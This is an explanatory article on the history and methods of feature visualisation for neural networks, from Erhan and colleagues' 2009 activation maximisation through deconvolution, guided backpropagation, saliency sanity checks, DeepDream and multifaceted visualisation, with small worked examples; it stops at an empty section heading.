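# Neuron visualisation tools and the history of feature visualisation for neural networks

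## What a neuron is and three ways to look at one

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for showing what a single neuron in an artificial neural network responds to. It belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process adjusts the constants in that chain, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nobody chooses what the intermediate numbers will stand for. Feature visualisation is one way to find out after training, by picking one of those numbers and collecting or constructing inputs that make it large. Some authors use the term only for the constructed inputs, which are usually pictures.

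Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, constructed the first feature visualisations, for networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. By 2026 anyone could look up individual neurons of large language models on public websites and see example texts and short descriptions for them. This material is now fairly easy to produce, but how much it explains is harder to say and depends on what a neuron is and how one examines it.

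### Neurons, channels and directions

A neuron, or unit, computes one number. It multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In symbols, a = f(w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming values, w is the list of weights, and b is the bias. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on a given input, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero.

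*Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page by Feucht and Bau (2024), works through a small example. The incoming values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.666, which is positive, so that is the activation. A second neuron has the same incoming values but weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum is negative, about −3.02, so its activation is 0. Neurons that share their incoming values make up a layer, and their activations are the incoming values for the next layer.

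A convolutional image network slides one small grid of weights across the whole image and computes the same kind of sum at every position, producing a map of activations called a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer as a cube of activations, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Some researchers use "neuron" for a single cell of this cube, while Feucht and Bau use it for a whole channel. Most work on visualising image networks also uses it for a channel, partly because there are far fewer channels to look at. InceptionV1, a Google image classifier often used in this literature, has a little over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers, according to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*. Adding up or averaging a channel's activations over all positions reduces it to one number.

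In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the neurons that people visualise sit in the MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layers"). The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. An MLP block takes one token's vector, computes a wider list of hidden values from it, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives four times as wide as typical, and then projects back down to the original width. Each hidden value is a neuron. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the block's output, leaving out the bias, as a sum over neurons:

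output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

Each neuron has two vectors. The first, k, determines its activation. The neuron multiplies the second, v, by that activation and adds the result to the output. The 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied had 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in all.

Many newer models use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and its activation is σ(g·x)(u·x), where σ is a nonlinear function (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*). Since u·x can have either sign, the activation can be large and negative as well as large and positive, so a list of the neuron's highest activations covers only one end of its range.

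A network doesn't have to keep one concept per neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, read as a single quantity, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. A single neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat directions as the basic unit, partly because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Single neurons are still a sensible place to start. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that random directions in an image network often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. For language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse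 a basis as the directions extracted by sparse autoencoders, a later tool that requires a second round of training.

### Weights, data or gradients

The most direct way to study a neuron is to read its weights. If a neuron takes its input straight from the pixels, it has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as an image. Deeper in the network, the weights connect to other neurons, and a weight of 0.8 on neuron 212 means little unless you know what neuron 212 responds to. Olah and colleagues dealt with this by working upwards from early neurons. They first established that certain early neurons in InceptionV1 detect short curves, then looked at the 5×5 grid of weights from one of them to a later neuron. The positive weights lay along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. This arrangement shows how the later neuron detects longer curves.

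A neuron's weights are easier to read in a language model, because the model already contains a matrix that turns its final vectors into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector by that matrix shows which tokens score highest. Avrahamy and colleagues build on this by splitting one neuron's weights into several component vectors, each of which scores a few tokens far higher or lower than the rest. The splitting requires neither data nor running the model. To test the components, they had a language model write sentences that did and did not match a component's description, then checked whether the matching ones activated the neuron more strongly. Between 46 and 71 percent of components passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17 to 25 percent for a random baseline. However, the descriptions drew partly on examples from two million tokens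 of real text, so the result doesn't test weight-reading alone.

One way to look at a neuron is to run the network on every item in a dataset, record the neuron's activation each time, and rank the items by activation. The few items at the top are the neuron's top-activating examples. For a vision model they are images, and for a language model they are stretches of text that end at the token where the neuron fired. This method requires running the network and recording its activations, but not understanding its weights. Every example is a real input, and items further down the ranking show what activates the neuron only moderately.

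It is hard to work out what the examples have in common. Erhan and colleagues noted earlier that there is no obvious number of examples to keep, and that perhaps only part of each input is responsible for the activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a unit that fires for a picture of a bird on a branch, and may be responding to either the bird or the branch. The dataset may not contain an image that would settle which.

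So why not make the image? This is activation maximisation, and it needs gradients, which in practice means full access to the network's weights. Start from random noise. Compute how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, which is the gradient, and move every pixel a little in the direction that helps. Then repeat:

x(next) = x + ε · ∂a/∂x

Here ε is a small step size. Training a network uses the same machinery but changes the weights instead of the input. Erhan and colleagues also fixed the overall size of the input, because otherwise the search could raise many neurons' activations just by making every number bigger. For images this is not enough, since a free search over pixels tends to end in unrecognisable noise, and most later work adds constraints to prevent that. The method is hard to apply to text for a different reason, which is that no word lies a tiny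 step away from another.

### A neuron with two inputs

A small example shows how ranking and optimisation can give different results for the same neuron. The neuron is a(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), and the dataset has three points, each of length 1.

| Input | Sum before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0 |
| (0.894, −0.447), not in the data | 1.74 | 1.74 |

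This neuron is small enough to understand fully from its weights. Increasing the first coordinate raises the activation, increasing the second lowers it half as much, and the sum must exceed a threshold of 0.5 for the neuron to activate. Ranking the inputs by activation puts (1, 0) first, with an activation of 1.5.

Among all inputs of length 1, the weighted sum is largest for the one that points the same way as the weights (2, −1). That input is (2, −1) divided by √5, or about (0.894, −0.447), and it gives an activation of √5 − 0.5, about 1.74. Erhan and colleagues point out that, for first-layer units in general, the input of a fixed size that gives the highest activation is proportional to the weights.

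Gradient ascent can get there too, but it gets stuck if it starts at (0.6, 0.8), because the ReLU is flat there and the gradient is zero. Erhan and colleagues maximised the sum before the nonlinearity, which avoids the problem. The gradient of that sum is (2, −1) everywhere. From the same point, with a step size of 0.5 and the input scaled back to length 1 after each step, the search moves to (0.98, 0.18), then (0.99, −0.16), then (0.95, −0.31), and the sum rises from −0.1 to 1.28, 1.63 and 1.71.

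The best input has a negative second coordinate, which no point in the data has. If the coordinates were pixel brightnesses, with 0 for black, no photograph could contain it. If negative values are forbidden, the best input is (1, 0) again, so the extra 0.24 of activation comes entirely from allowing values that never occur in the data. Erhan and colleagues got worse results on their digit images when they kept pixel values between 0 and 1, so they let the values go outside that range. They reasoned that a picture of what a unit computes need not be a possible input.

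Ranking dataset examples can miss differences between neurons that search reveals. Consider a second neuron, ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5). Its activation matches the first neuron's on all three data points, so no ranking over this dataset could tell the two apart. The top example, (1, 0), has a zero in the second coordinate, so it doesn't show that this coordinate matters. Search does distinguish the neurons, because the second neuron's best input is about (0.555, −0.832), with activation 3.11. However, if the network only ever receives inputs like the three in the dataset, the two neurons do the same job, and the difference between their optimised inputs only concerns inputs the network never receives.

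Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert supported optimisation, arguing that it separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely tends to accompany the cause. *Zoom In* later presented optimised images alongside dataset examples, which seems the better position. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the image is evidence of what makes the neuron fire. Dataset examples show how the neuron responds to ordinary inputs, and may reveal a second kind of input that optimisation missed.

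The idea of looking for a best input came from neuroscience, where researchers call it a cell's preferred stimulus. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in a cat's visual cortex, but the cells did not respond to spots of light. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a cell then fired "like a machine gun" when they slid a black dot into their apparatus. Cells of this kind turned out to prefer edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists now use both of the methods above. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, researchers built computer models of individual macaque cells, used gradients to synthesise the images that excited each model most and least, and ranked more than a million natural images.

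Wherever the toy neuron fires, its activation rises fastest when the input moves along the same direction, (2, −1). Many real cells don't work this way. According to *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, the small change that most increases a retinal cell's response can vary systematically with the image the eye is already seeing, so no single most exciting stimulus can sum up what such a cell does. A neuron deep in an artificial network has several nonlinear layers beneath it, so there is no reason to expect it to be simpler in this respect.

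### Firing, effect and reliance

Rankings and optimised images both show what makes a neuron fire, but not how the neuron then affects the output. If the toy neuron feeds a yes-or-no decision with a weight of 3, the input (1, 0) makes it add 4.5 in favour of "yes". If the weight were −3, it would add 4.5 in favour of "no", but its top example and optimised input would stay the same. Finding the neuron's effect requires either examining its outgoing weights (the vector v in a transformer) or steering, which means forcing the neuron to a chosen value and watching how the output changes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that its own pictures help show what a network detects but leave open how it gets from there to a decision.

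A network may not rely on a neuron even if that neuron affects its total. For example, we can add an identical neuron to the toy network, also with an outgoing weight of 3, and make the answer "yes" whenever the total exceeds 2. For the input (1, 0), the total is 9. Removing either neuron lowers it to 4.5, but the answer is still "yes", so the decision doesn't depend on either neuron alone.

Ablation, the usual test of reliance, means switching the neuron off and measuring what gets worse. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which removing a single unit that responded to snow cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent. This is good evidence that the classifier used the unit, which we could not have learned just from seeing that the unit responds to photographs of snow. Like ranking, ablation depends on the data. On the input (0, 1) the toy neuron's activation is already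 0, so switching it off changes nothing, and a test set full of such points would make the neuron look useless.

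## The first pictures of what neurons respond to, 2009–2014

By 2009 researchers commonly drew the weights of a network's first layer as small images, with bright areas where light raises a neuron's activation and dark areas where light lowers it. Erhan and colleagues noted that these images often look like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits, and like edges at various angles in networks trained on patches of photographs.

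Drawing a neuron's weights as a picture doesn't work for a second-layer neuron, because its weights don't connect to pixels. Another group had published a workaround in 2008 that took the first-layer drawings most strongly connected to the second-layer neuron, multiplied each by its connecting weight, and added them up. On photographs, this produced shapes such as corners. But it is unclear how many drawings to include, and the sum ignores the nonlinear function between the layers. Suppose one first-layer neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron adds the two with weights of 1. The second-layer neuron fires for every x except 0, but the weighted sum of the two drawings is a blank picture, since 1 − 1 = 0.

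### Searching for the best input

Erhan and colleagues treated the problem as one of constrained optimisation. Keeping the trained weights θ fixed, they looked for

x* = arg max hᵢⱼ(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here hᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i in layer j, and ‖x‖ is the length of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. They set ρ to the average length of the images in the dataset and rescaled the input to that length after every gradient step.

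They tried this on two kinds of network, both with three hidden layers and able to learn without labels. A stacked denoising autoencoder learns to restore randomly corrupted images. A deep belief network learns a probability distribution over images, so it can generate new ones. They used 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels and 100,000 photograph patches of 12×12 pixels. For each neuron, they started the search from nine different sets of random pixels and kept the result with the highest activation.

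Some of the third-layer images for the digit networks looked like rough digits. For the photograph patches, the deep belief network's second layer produced gratings and edges, and the autoencoder's second and third layers produced corners, among other things. The second-layer images corrected an impression left by the first-layer drawings, in which the deep belief network had looked like a poor model of photographs because its weights lacked the clean edges that the autoencoder had.

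Erhan and colleagues were most surprised that the nine starting points usually led to roughly the same image. The activation of a neuron with two layers beneath it could easily have many separate peaks, and a search that only moves uphill will stop at the nearest one. They also fed each neuron's best image to the other neurons and found that it mostly excited only the neuron it came from.

On slightly larger patches of 20×20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single image. Erhan and colleagues suspected that it had done so earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple data. This is a serious limitation, because one picture describes a neuron well only if the neuron's activation has one main peak. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a Stanford web page, addressed part of the problem by showing a neuron's best input together with the directions in which that input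 could change without much effect on the activation.

### A face neuron and a cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, applied the same kind of search to a far larger network. They wanted to know whether a network could develop a face detector without labels showing which images contained faces. They trained it on 200×200-pixel frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had nine layers and 1 billion trainable weights, roughly 100 times as many as other large networks of the time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The training objective favoured reconstructing the input accurately while keeping most features inactive.

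They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random objects. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, counted any activation above the threshold as "face", and recorded the best accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "not a face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network before training | 67.0% |
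| Best of 100,000 simple linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because Le and colleagues picked the best neuron and threshold using the test images. But they picked the best untrained neuron the same way, and it barely beat guessing the same answer every time, so most of the improvement must come from training. When they removed the training images in which a standard face detector found a face and trained again, the best neuron reached only 72.5 percent. Other neurons detected human bodies with about 77 percent accuracy and cat faces with about 75 percent, on test sets with the same share of positives.

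To see what the face neuron responded to, Le and colleagues looked at the 48 test images that activated it most and also searched for the input of length 1 that would activate it most. They used both methods because ranking can pick up noise and the search can get stuck on a local maximum. Both methods produced faces, but the neuron still misclassified more than 18 percent of the test images at its best threshold. Le and colleagues could learn this only by measuring it, because the optimised image would look much the same if the neuron were a near-perfect face detector.

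### Running the network backwards

In 2012 a convolutional network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 16.4 percent of images, a measure called top-5 error, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus complained that nobody knew why such networks worked so well, so researchers could improve them only by trial and error.

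Zeiler and Fergus had two objections to activation maximisation. It needs a carefully chosen starting point, and the single input it produces doesn't show how much an input can vary while the neuron keeps firing. They argued that examining small changes around that input wouldn't help much, because the range of inputs that activate a deep neuron is too complicated for a local approximation. Instead, they started from real images and traced strong activations back to the pixels.

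In AlexNet, max pooling often follows a convolution and a ReLU. It divides a channel into small regions and keeps only the largest value in each. Pooling discards the positions of those values, so it has no exact inverse. The deconvolution method works around this.

1. Run an image through the network. At every pooling layer, record which position in each region held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
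2. Choose one activation in the channel of interest and set every other activation in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros around it.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero, because activations after a ReLU are never negative.
5. Filter: convolve the result with the layer's own filters, flipped horizontally and vertically.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, skipping step 3 where there is no pooling, until the result is an image.

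For example, if a pooling region held 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the forward pass keeps 0.9 and the switch records the second position. If 0.5 later comes back down to that region, unpooling puts it in the second position, giving 0, 0.5, 0 and 0. The procedure needs no further training. Its output looks like a fragment of the original photograph, with some parts stronger than others.

For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations across 50,000 validation images and displayed each reconstruction beside the image patch it came from. Second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer channels to textures such as mesh, and to text. Some fourth-layer channels responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer channels to whole objects, such as keyboards, in a range of positions. Other researchers reported around the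 same time that random directions in a layer can also produce neat groups like these, so the groups don't prove that single channels are special.

The reconstructions were most useful when the patches seemed to have nothing in common. For one fifth-layer channel, the patches showed a variety of foreground objects, but the reconstructions highlighted the grass behind them. A viewer who saw only the patches might well have guessed wrongly what the channel responded to, or given up on it.

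Zeiler and Fergus checked some reconstructions by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording a channel's total activation at each position. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in the reconstruction. They show results for only three photographs, but the test is direct because it changes the input and measures the effect. The experiment also showed that what activates a channel can differ from what matters most to the classifier. In a photograph of a car, the most active fifth-layer channel responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel worsened the classifier's answer most.

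### Repairing AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus also used pictures of AlexNet's first two layers to look for faults in its design. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, which is false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely. They blamed the aliasing on AlexNet's stride of 4: its first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time.

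Zeiler and Fergus shrank AlexNet's first-layer filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7 and reduced the stride to 2. The new pictures were cleaner, and fewer first-layer filters were "dead". A single network's top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.2 percent to 16.5 percent. The smaller filters and stride may not account for the whole gain, because their network also had full connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers, where AlexNet had left some out to fit on two graphics processors.

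This is a good example of neuron pictures helping with engineering. The pictures suggested where to look, but an ordinary accuracy test was needed to show that the redesigned network was better, because cleaner pictures don't necessarily mean better classification.

### An image for each class

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, returned to activation maximisation and used it on an ImageNet classifier. Le and colleagues had needed a labelled test set to find out which neuron detected faces. A classifier trained with labels has one output neuron for each category, so Simonyan and colleagues already knew which neuron to maximise. Writing S_c(I) for the score that the network gives category c on image I, they looked for

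arg max S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term, an L2 penalty, subtracts the sum of the squared pixel values multiplied by a constant λ. It limits the size of the image, as the fixed length did in 2009. If the score were just a weighted sum, w·I + b, the best image would be w/(2λ), which points in the same direction as the weights, as it would with a fixed length. A larger λ makes the image fainter. In a deep network the two methods can give different images, because the penalty lets the search accept a larger image in exchange for a higher score.

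Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result at the end. They maximised a category's raw score rather than the probability that the network computes from it. The probabilities of all categories add up to 1, so a search could raise one just by lowering the scores of the others. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less clear. Maximising the raw score produced recognisable images, often with several aspects of a category mixed together. Researchers after 2014 used stronger penalties and other constraints to make such images look more natural.

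The same paper introduced saliency maps, which explain a network's response to a real photograph rather than construct a new image. A saliency map shows the size of the class score's gradient at each pixel, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. The maps tended to highlight the object, even though the training labels gave only its name and not its location. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where their error was 46.4 percent. The winner, which was trained on labelled boxes, had an error of 29.9 percent.

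They also showed that deconvolution is almost the same calculation as this gradient. Both methods go backwards through a convolution by convolving with the flipped filter, and through max pooling by sending the value to the position that held the maximum, which is what a switch does. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. The gradient lets a value through if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass, while deconvolution lets it through if the value coming back is itself positive.

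### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules. They had built an image classifier without pooling layers, so it had no switches to record, and deconvolution gave no recognisable shapes for its higher layers. They reasoned that a neuron high in the network responds to many different patterns, so the backward pass needs information from a particular photograph. Their method, guided backpropagation, gets this information from each ReLU's input during the forward pass. It passes a value back through the ReLU only if that input and the value are both positive.

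In this example, four neurons in one layer each receive a value on the backward pass.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU, forward pass | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Value coming back from above | 5 | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Gradient passes on | 5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

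Neuron 3 was active and pushed the chosen neuron's activation down. The gradient includes that negative evidence, but guided backpropagation removes it. The resulting pictures were much sharper than those from either older method. Springenberg and colleagues also added pooling to their trained network so that deconvolution would have switches to use, and judged by eye that guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures.

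### Pictures that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether pictures like these depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet classifier with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down, and made new pictures at each stage. The plain gradient pictures changed, but the guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same, even though the network could no longer classify anything.

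In a second test they trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise meaningless answers. The guided backpropagation pictures changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could easily take for a sensible explanation. An edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had worked out why this might happen. When a layer applies many random filters to one small patch of a photograph, a filter fires only if its weights overlap positively with the patch. The filters that fire have this in common and otherwise differ at random, so averaging them cancels the differences and leaves something close to the patch. Guided backpropagation computes roughly that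 average, because it uses only filters that fired and gives them only positive weights. The plain gradient gives them positive and negative weights at random, so the sum is noise. Nie and colleagues proved this for a simple network with random weights and enough filters. They also showed that deconvolution behaves much the same way when the network has max pooling, because the switches mostly pick out positions where filters fired.

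Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that deconvolution and several related methods are also unaffected by changes to a network's later layers. Others have since argued that the randomisation test is too harsh. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that most ImageNet photographs have one object in the middle. A picture from an untrained network and a correct picture from a trained one may both highlight that object, so the two can match even when the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld built images that each combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a certain group. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one.

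Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected that the test favours noisy methods, since two noisy pictures never look alike. They blurred parts of photographs and checked whether the class score changed most when the blurred parts were those a method had marked as important. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient.

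These results rule out the strongest reading of the 2018 findings, that guided backpropagation never depends on the trained weights. But they don't show that the fine detail depends on those weights, and Nie and colleagues argue that it comes from the photograph. The trained weights probably influence which regions light up, while the crisp outlines within those regions come mostly from the image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes a similar view, treating such pictures as showing which input information a network uses rather than scoring individual pixels. The randomisation test is still in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to newer methods, but warns that scores can stay misleadingly high because some structure from the input survives the randomisation.

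Adebayo and colleagues tested pictures of class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had mostly pictured channels inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus's nine patches per channel are more reliable than their reconstructions, because the ranking comes from the forward pass and depends directly on the trained weights. The channel that seemed to respond to grass is harder to judge, since only the reconstructions suggested that it was responding to the grass. Covering the grass with the grey square, while leaving the foreground object visible, could settle the question by showing whether the activation drops.

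## Images optimised to excite a neuron, from 2015

Simonyan and colleagues had used only an L2 penalty to limit their search, and their class images were jumbled. From 2015 researchers added other limits, and the images became much clearer. Each limit also affects how to interpret an image, because the image reflects the limit as well as the neuron.

### Why an unlimited search produces noise

Gradient ascent without limits usually produces an image that looks like static. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly excites the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only noise. The noise is high-frequency, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

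A network can respond strongly to noise because many tiny changes add up. A colour image of 227×227 pixels consists of 154,587 numbers. If moving each number by 1 in the right direction, on a scale of 0 to 255, adds 0.001 to the activation, then changing them all adds about 155, as long as the network behaves roughly linearly over small changes. Nobody would notice the change in any one pixel. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, cite this linear behaviour as an explanation for why so many unnatural images produce extreme activations.

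If the search starts from a photograph, it can produce an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label from the network. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, changed the pixel values in a photograph of a ladybird by at most 1 percent of their full range, and the network ResNet50V2 then labelled it a monarch butterfly.

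This doesn't explain why the noise is high-frequency. Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on the first layer, where some filters detect coarse edges and others fine ones. The five coarsest edge filters had an average activation of 90, and the five finest 5.4. For both kinds to influence a second-layer neuron equally, the fine filters need larger weights. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it pushes the pixels towards fine detail. *Feature Visualization* points instead to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, which both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The two explanations are compatible, and neither paper presents its own as complete.

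### Decay, blur and clipping

Most of the remedies fit one general objective:

x* = arg max a(x) − R(x)

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, and R(x) is a penalty that is larger for images that look less natural. Each step of the search moves the image up the first gradient and down the second:

x(next) = x + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

The L2 penalty is the case R(x) = λ‖x‖². In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret such penalties as priors, or assumptions about which images are likely. If p(x) is the probability of image x, the matching penalty is −log p(x), up to a constant. An L2 penalty then assumes that every pixel varies independently around its average, which describes photographs poorly. The penalty also does little against noise, since shuffling an image's pixels leaves its L2 penalty unchanged.

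The survey recommends using the logarithm of a category's probability as a(x), rather than the raw score that Simonyan and colleagues maximised. It notes that an image with a high raw score for "hartebeest" will probably also excite the "impala" neuron, so it may not show what distinguishes the two antelopes. Taking the logarithm removes a factor of s from the gradient of the probability s. That factor is about 0.001 when the search starts and all 1,000 categories are equally likely, so without the logarithm the first steps would be tiny.

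Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r, which they applied to the image after every step:

x(next) = r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

This allows operations that are not the gradient of any penalty. They tried four. Decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which removes high frequencies. The other two clip the image by setting some pixels to zero. Clipping helps because the gradient is rarely zero anywhere, so the search fills even the background with patterns that add a little activation. One kind clips the pixels with the smallest values. The other clips the pixels that contribute least to the activation, estimated by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient.

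Each operation helped somewhat on its own, but combinations worked better. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations and picked four by looking at the results. The combination they used most had very weak decay, a slight blur every fourth step and no clipping. They found that people could nearly always guess an output neuron's category from a set of these images. Choosing settings by eye is practical, but it favours images that match what researchers expect to see.

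They also released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, a program that runs a trained network on live webcam video and draws every channel's activations as they change. The fifth layer, for example, appears as 256 small grey pictures. Selecting a channel shows its optimised images, its nine top-activating patches from the training set, and deconvolution pictures of those patches. Users can move or cover objects in front of the camera and watch how the channel responds.

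The live view showed that some channels responded to more than their top examples suggested. One fifth-layer channel's top nine patches all showed human faces, but the channel also responded to a cat in front of the camera and to a photograph of lions. Another channel's top patches showed dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. Flowers were partly visible in that channel's optimised images but absent from its top nine patches.

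### Total variation and DeepDream

Blurring removes noise, but it also softens the edges of objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used a more selective penalty called total variation. They were working on a related problem, reconstructing a photograph from a layer's activations. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, after raising each to a power β. For a single row of pixels it works like this:

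| Four neighbouring pixels | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (a sharp edge) | 1 | 1 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 (a gradual change) | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 (noise) | 3 | 3 |

Both β = 1 and larger values of β penalise noise heavily. Setting β = 1 penalises a sharp edge no more than a gradual change, so edges survive, but images tend to break up into flat patches. A larger β spreads changes over more pixels, which reduces this problem but makes images somewhat less sharp.

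The best-known optimised images come from DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced in *Inceptionism* (2015), a post on Google's research blog. DeepDream starts from a photograph instead of noise, and it amplifies a whole layer instead of one neuron. It maximises the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. The gradient of a² is 2a · ∂a/∂x, so a neuron with an activation of 3 has three times as much influence on the next step as an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1. If a cloud slightly excites some neurons that respond to birds, each step makes the cloud more birdlike, which excites those neurons further. The pictures look like hallucinations, and "dreaming" became a popular name for making images this way.

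A DeepDream image is weak evidence about any particular neuron because it depends on the photograph and on thousands of neurons at once. But the same post introduced jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. Noise that relies on exact pixel positions loses its effect after the shift, but a picture of an eye still excites an eye detector. Later methods kept jitter.

### Choosing where to start

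A neuron may respond to several kinds of image, but a search normally finds only one. Erhan and colleagues found that different random starting points often lead to the same image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) chose the starting points deliberately. For an output neuron such as "bell pepper", they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs in that category, recorded the activations each caused in a late layer, and grouped the photographs with similar activations into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started a search from each average.

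The "bell pepper" neuron yielded separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, and the "movie theater" neuron yielded both rows of seats and a building seen from the street. For each hidden neuron, the researchers clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated it most. The images for a single neuron had no noticeable variety in the first two layers, but differed more and more from the third layer on. One neuron near the output produced an apparent mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so it may respond to underwater scenes in general.

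Some of the variety comes from the photographs, because an average passes its colours and layout on to the finished image. But the search also changes what it starts from. When it started from stuffed peppers, it produced whole peppers, perhaps because the neuron doesn't respond to stuffing or whole peppers are much more common in the training set. For one hidden neuron, searches starting from a photocopier and a truck both produced a yellow dog.

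### Searching through a generator

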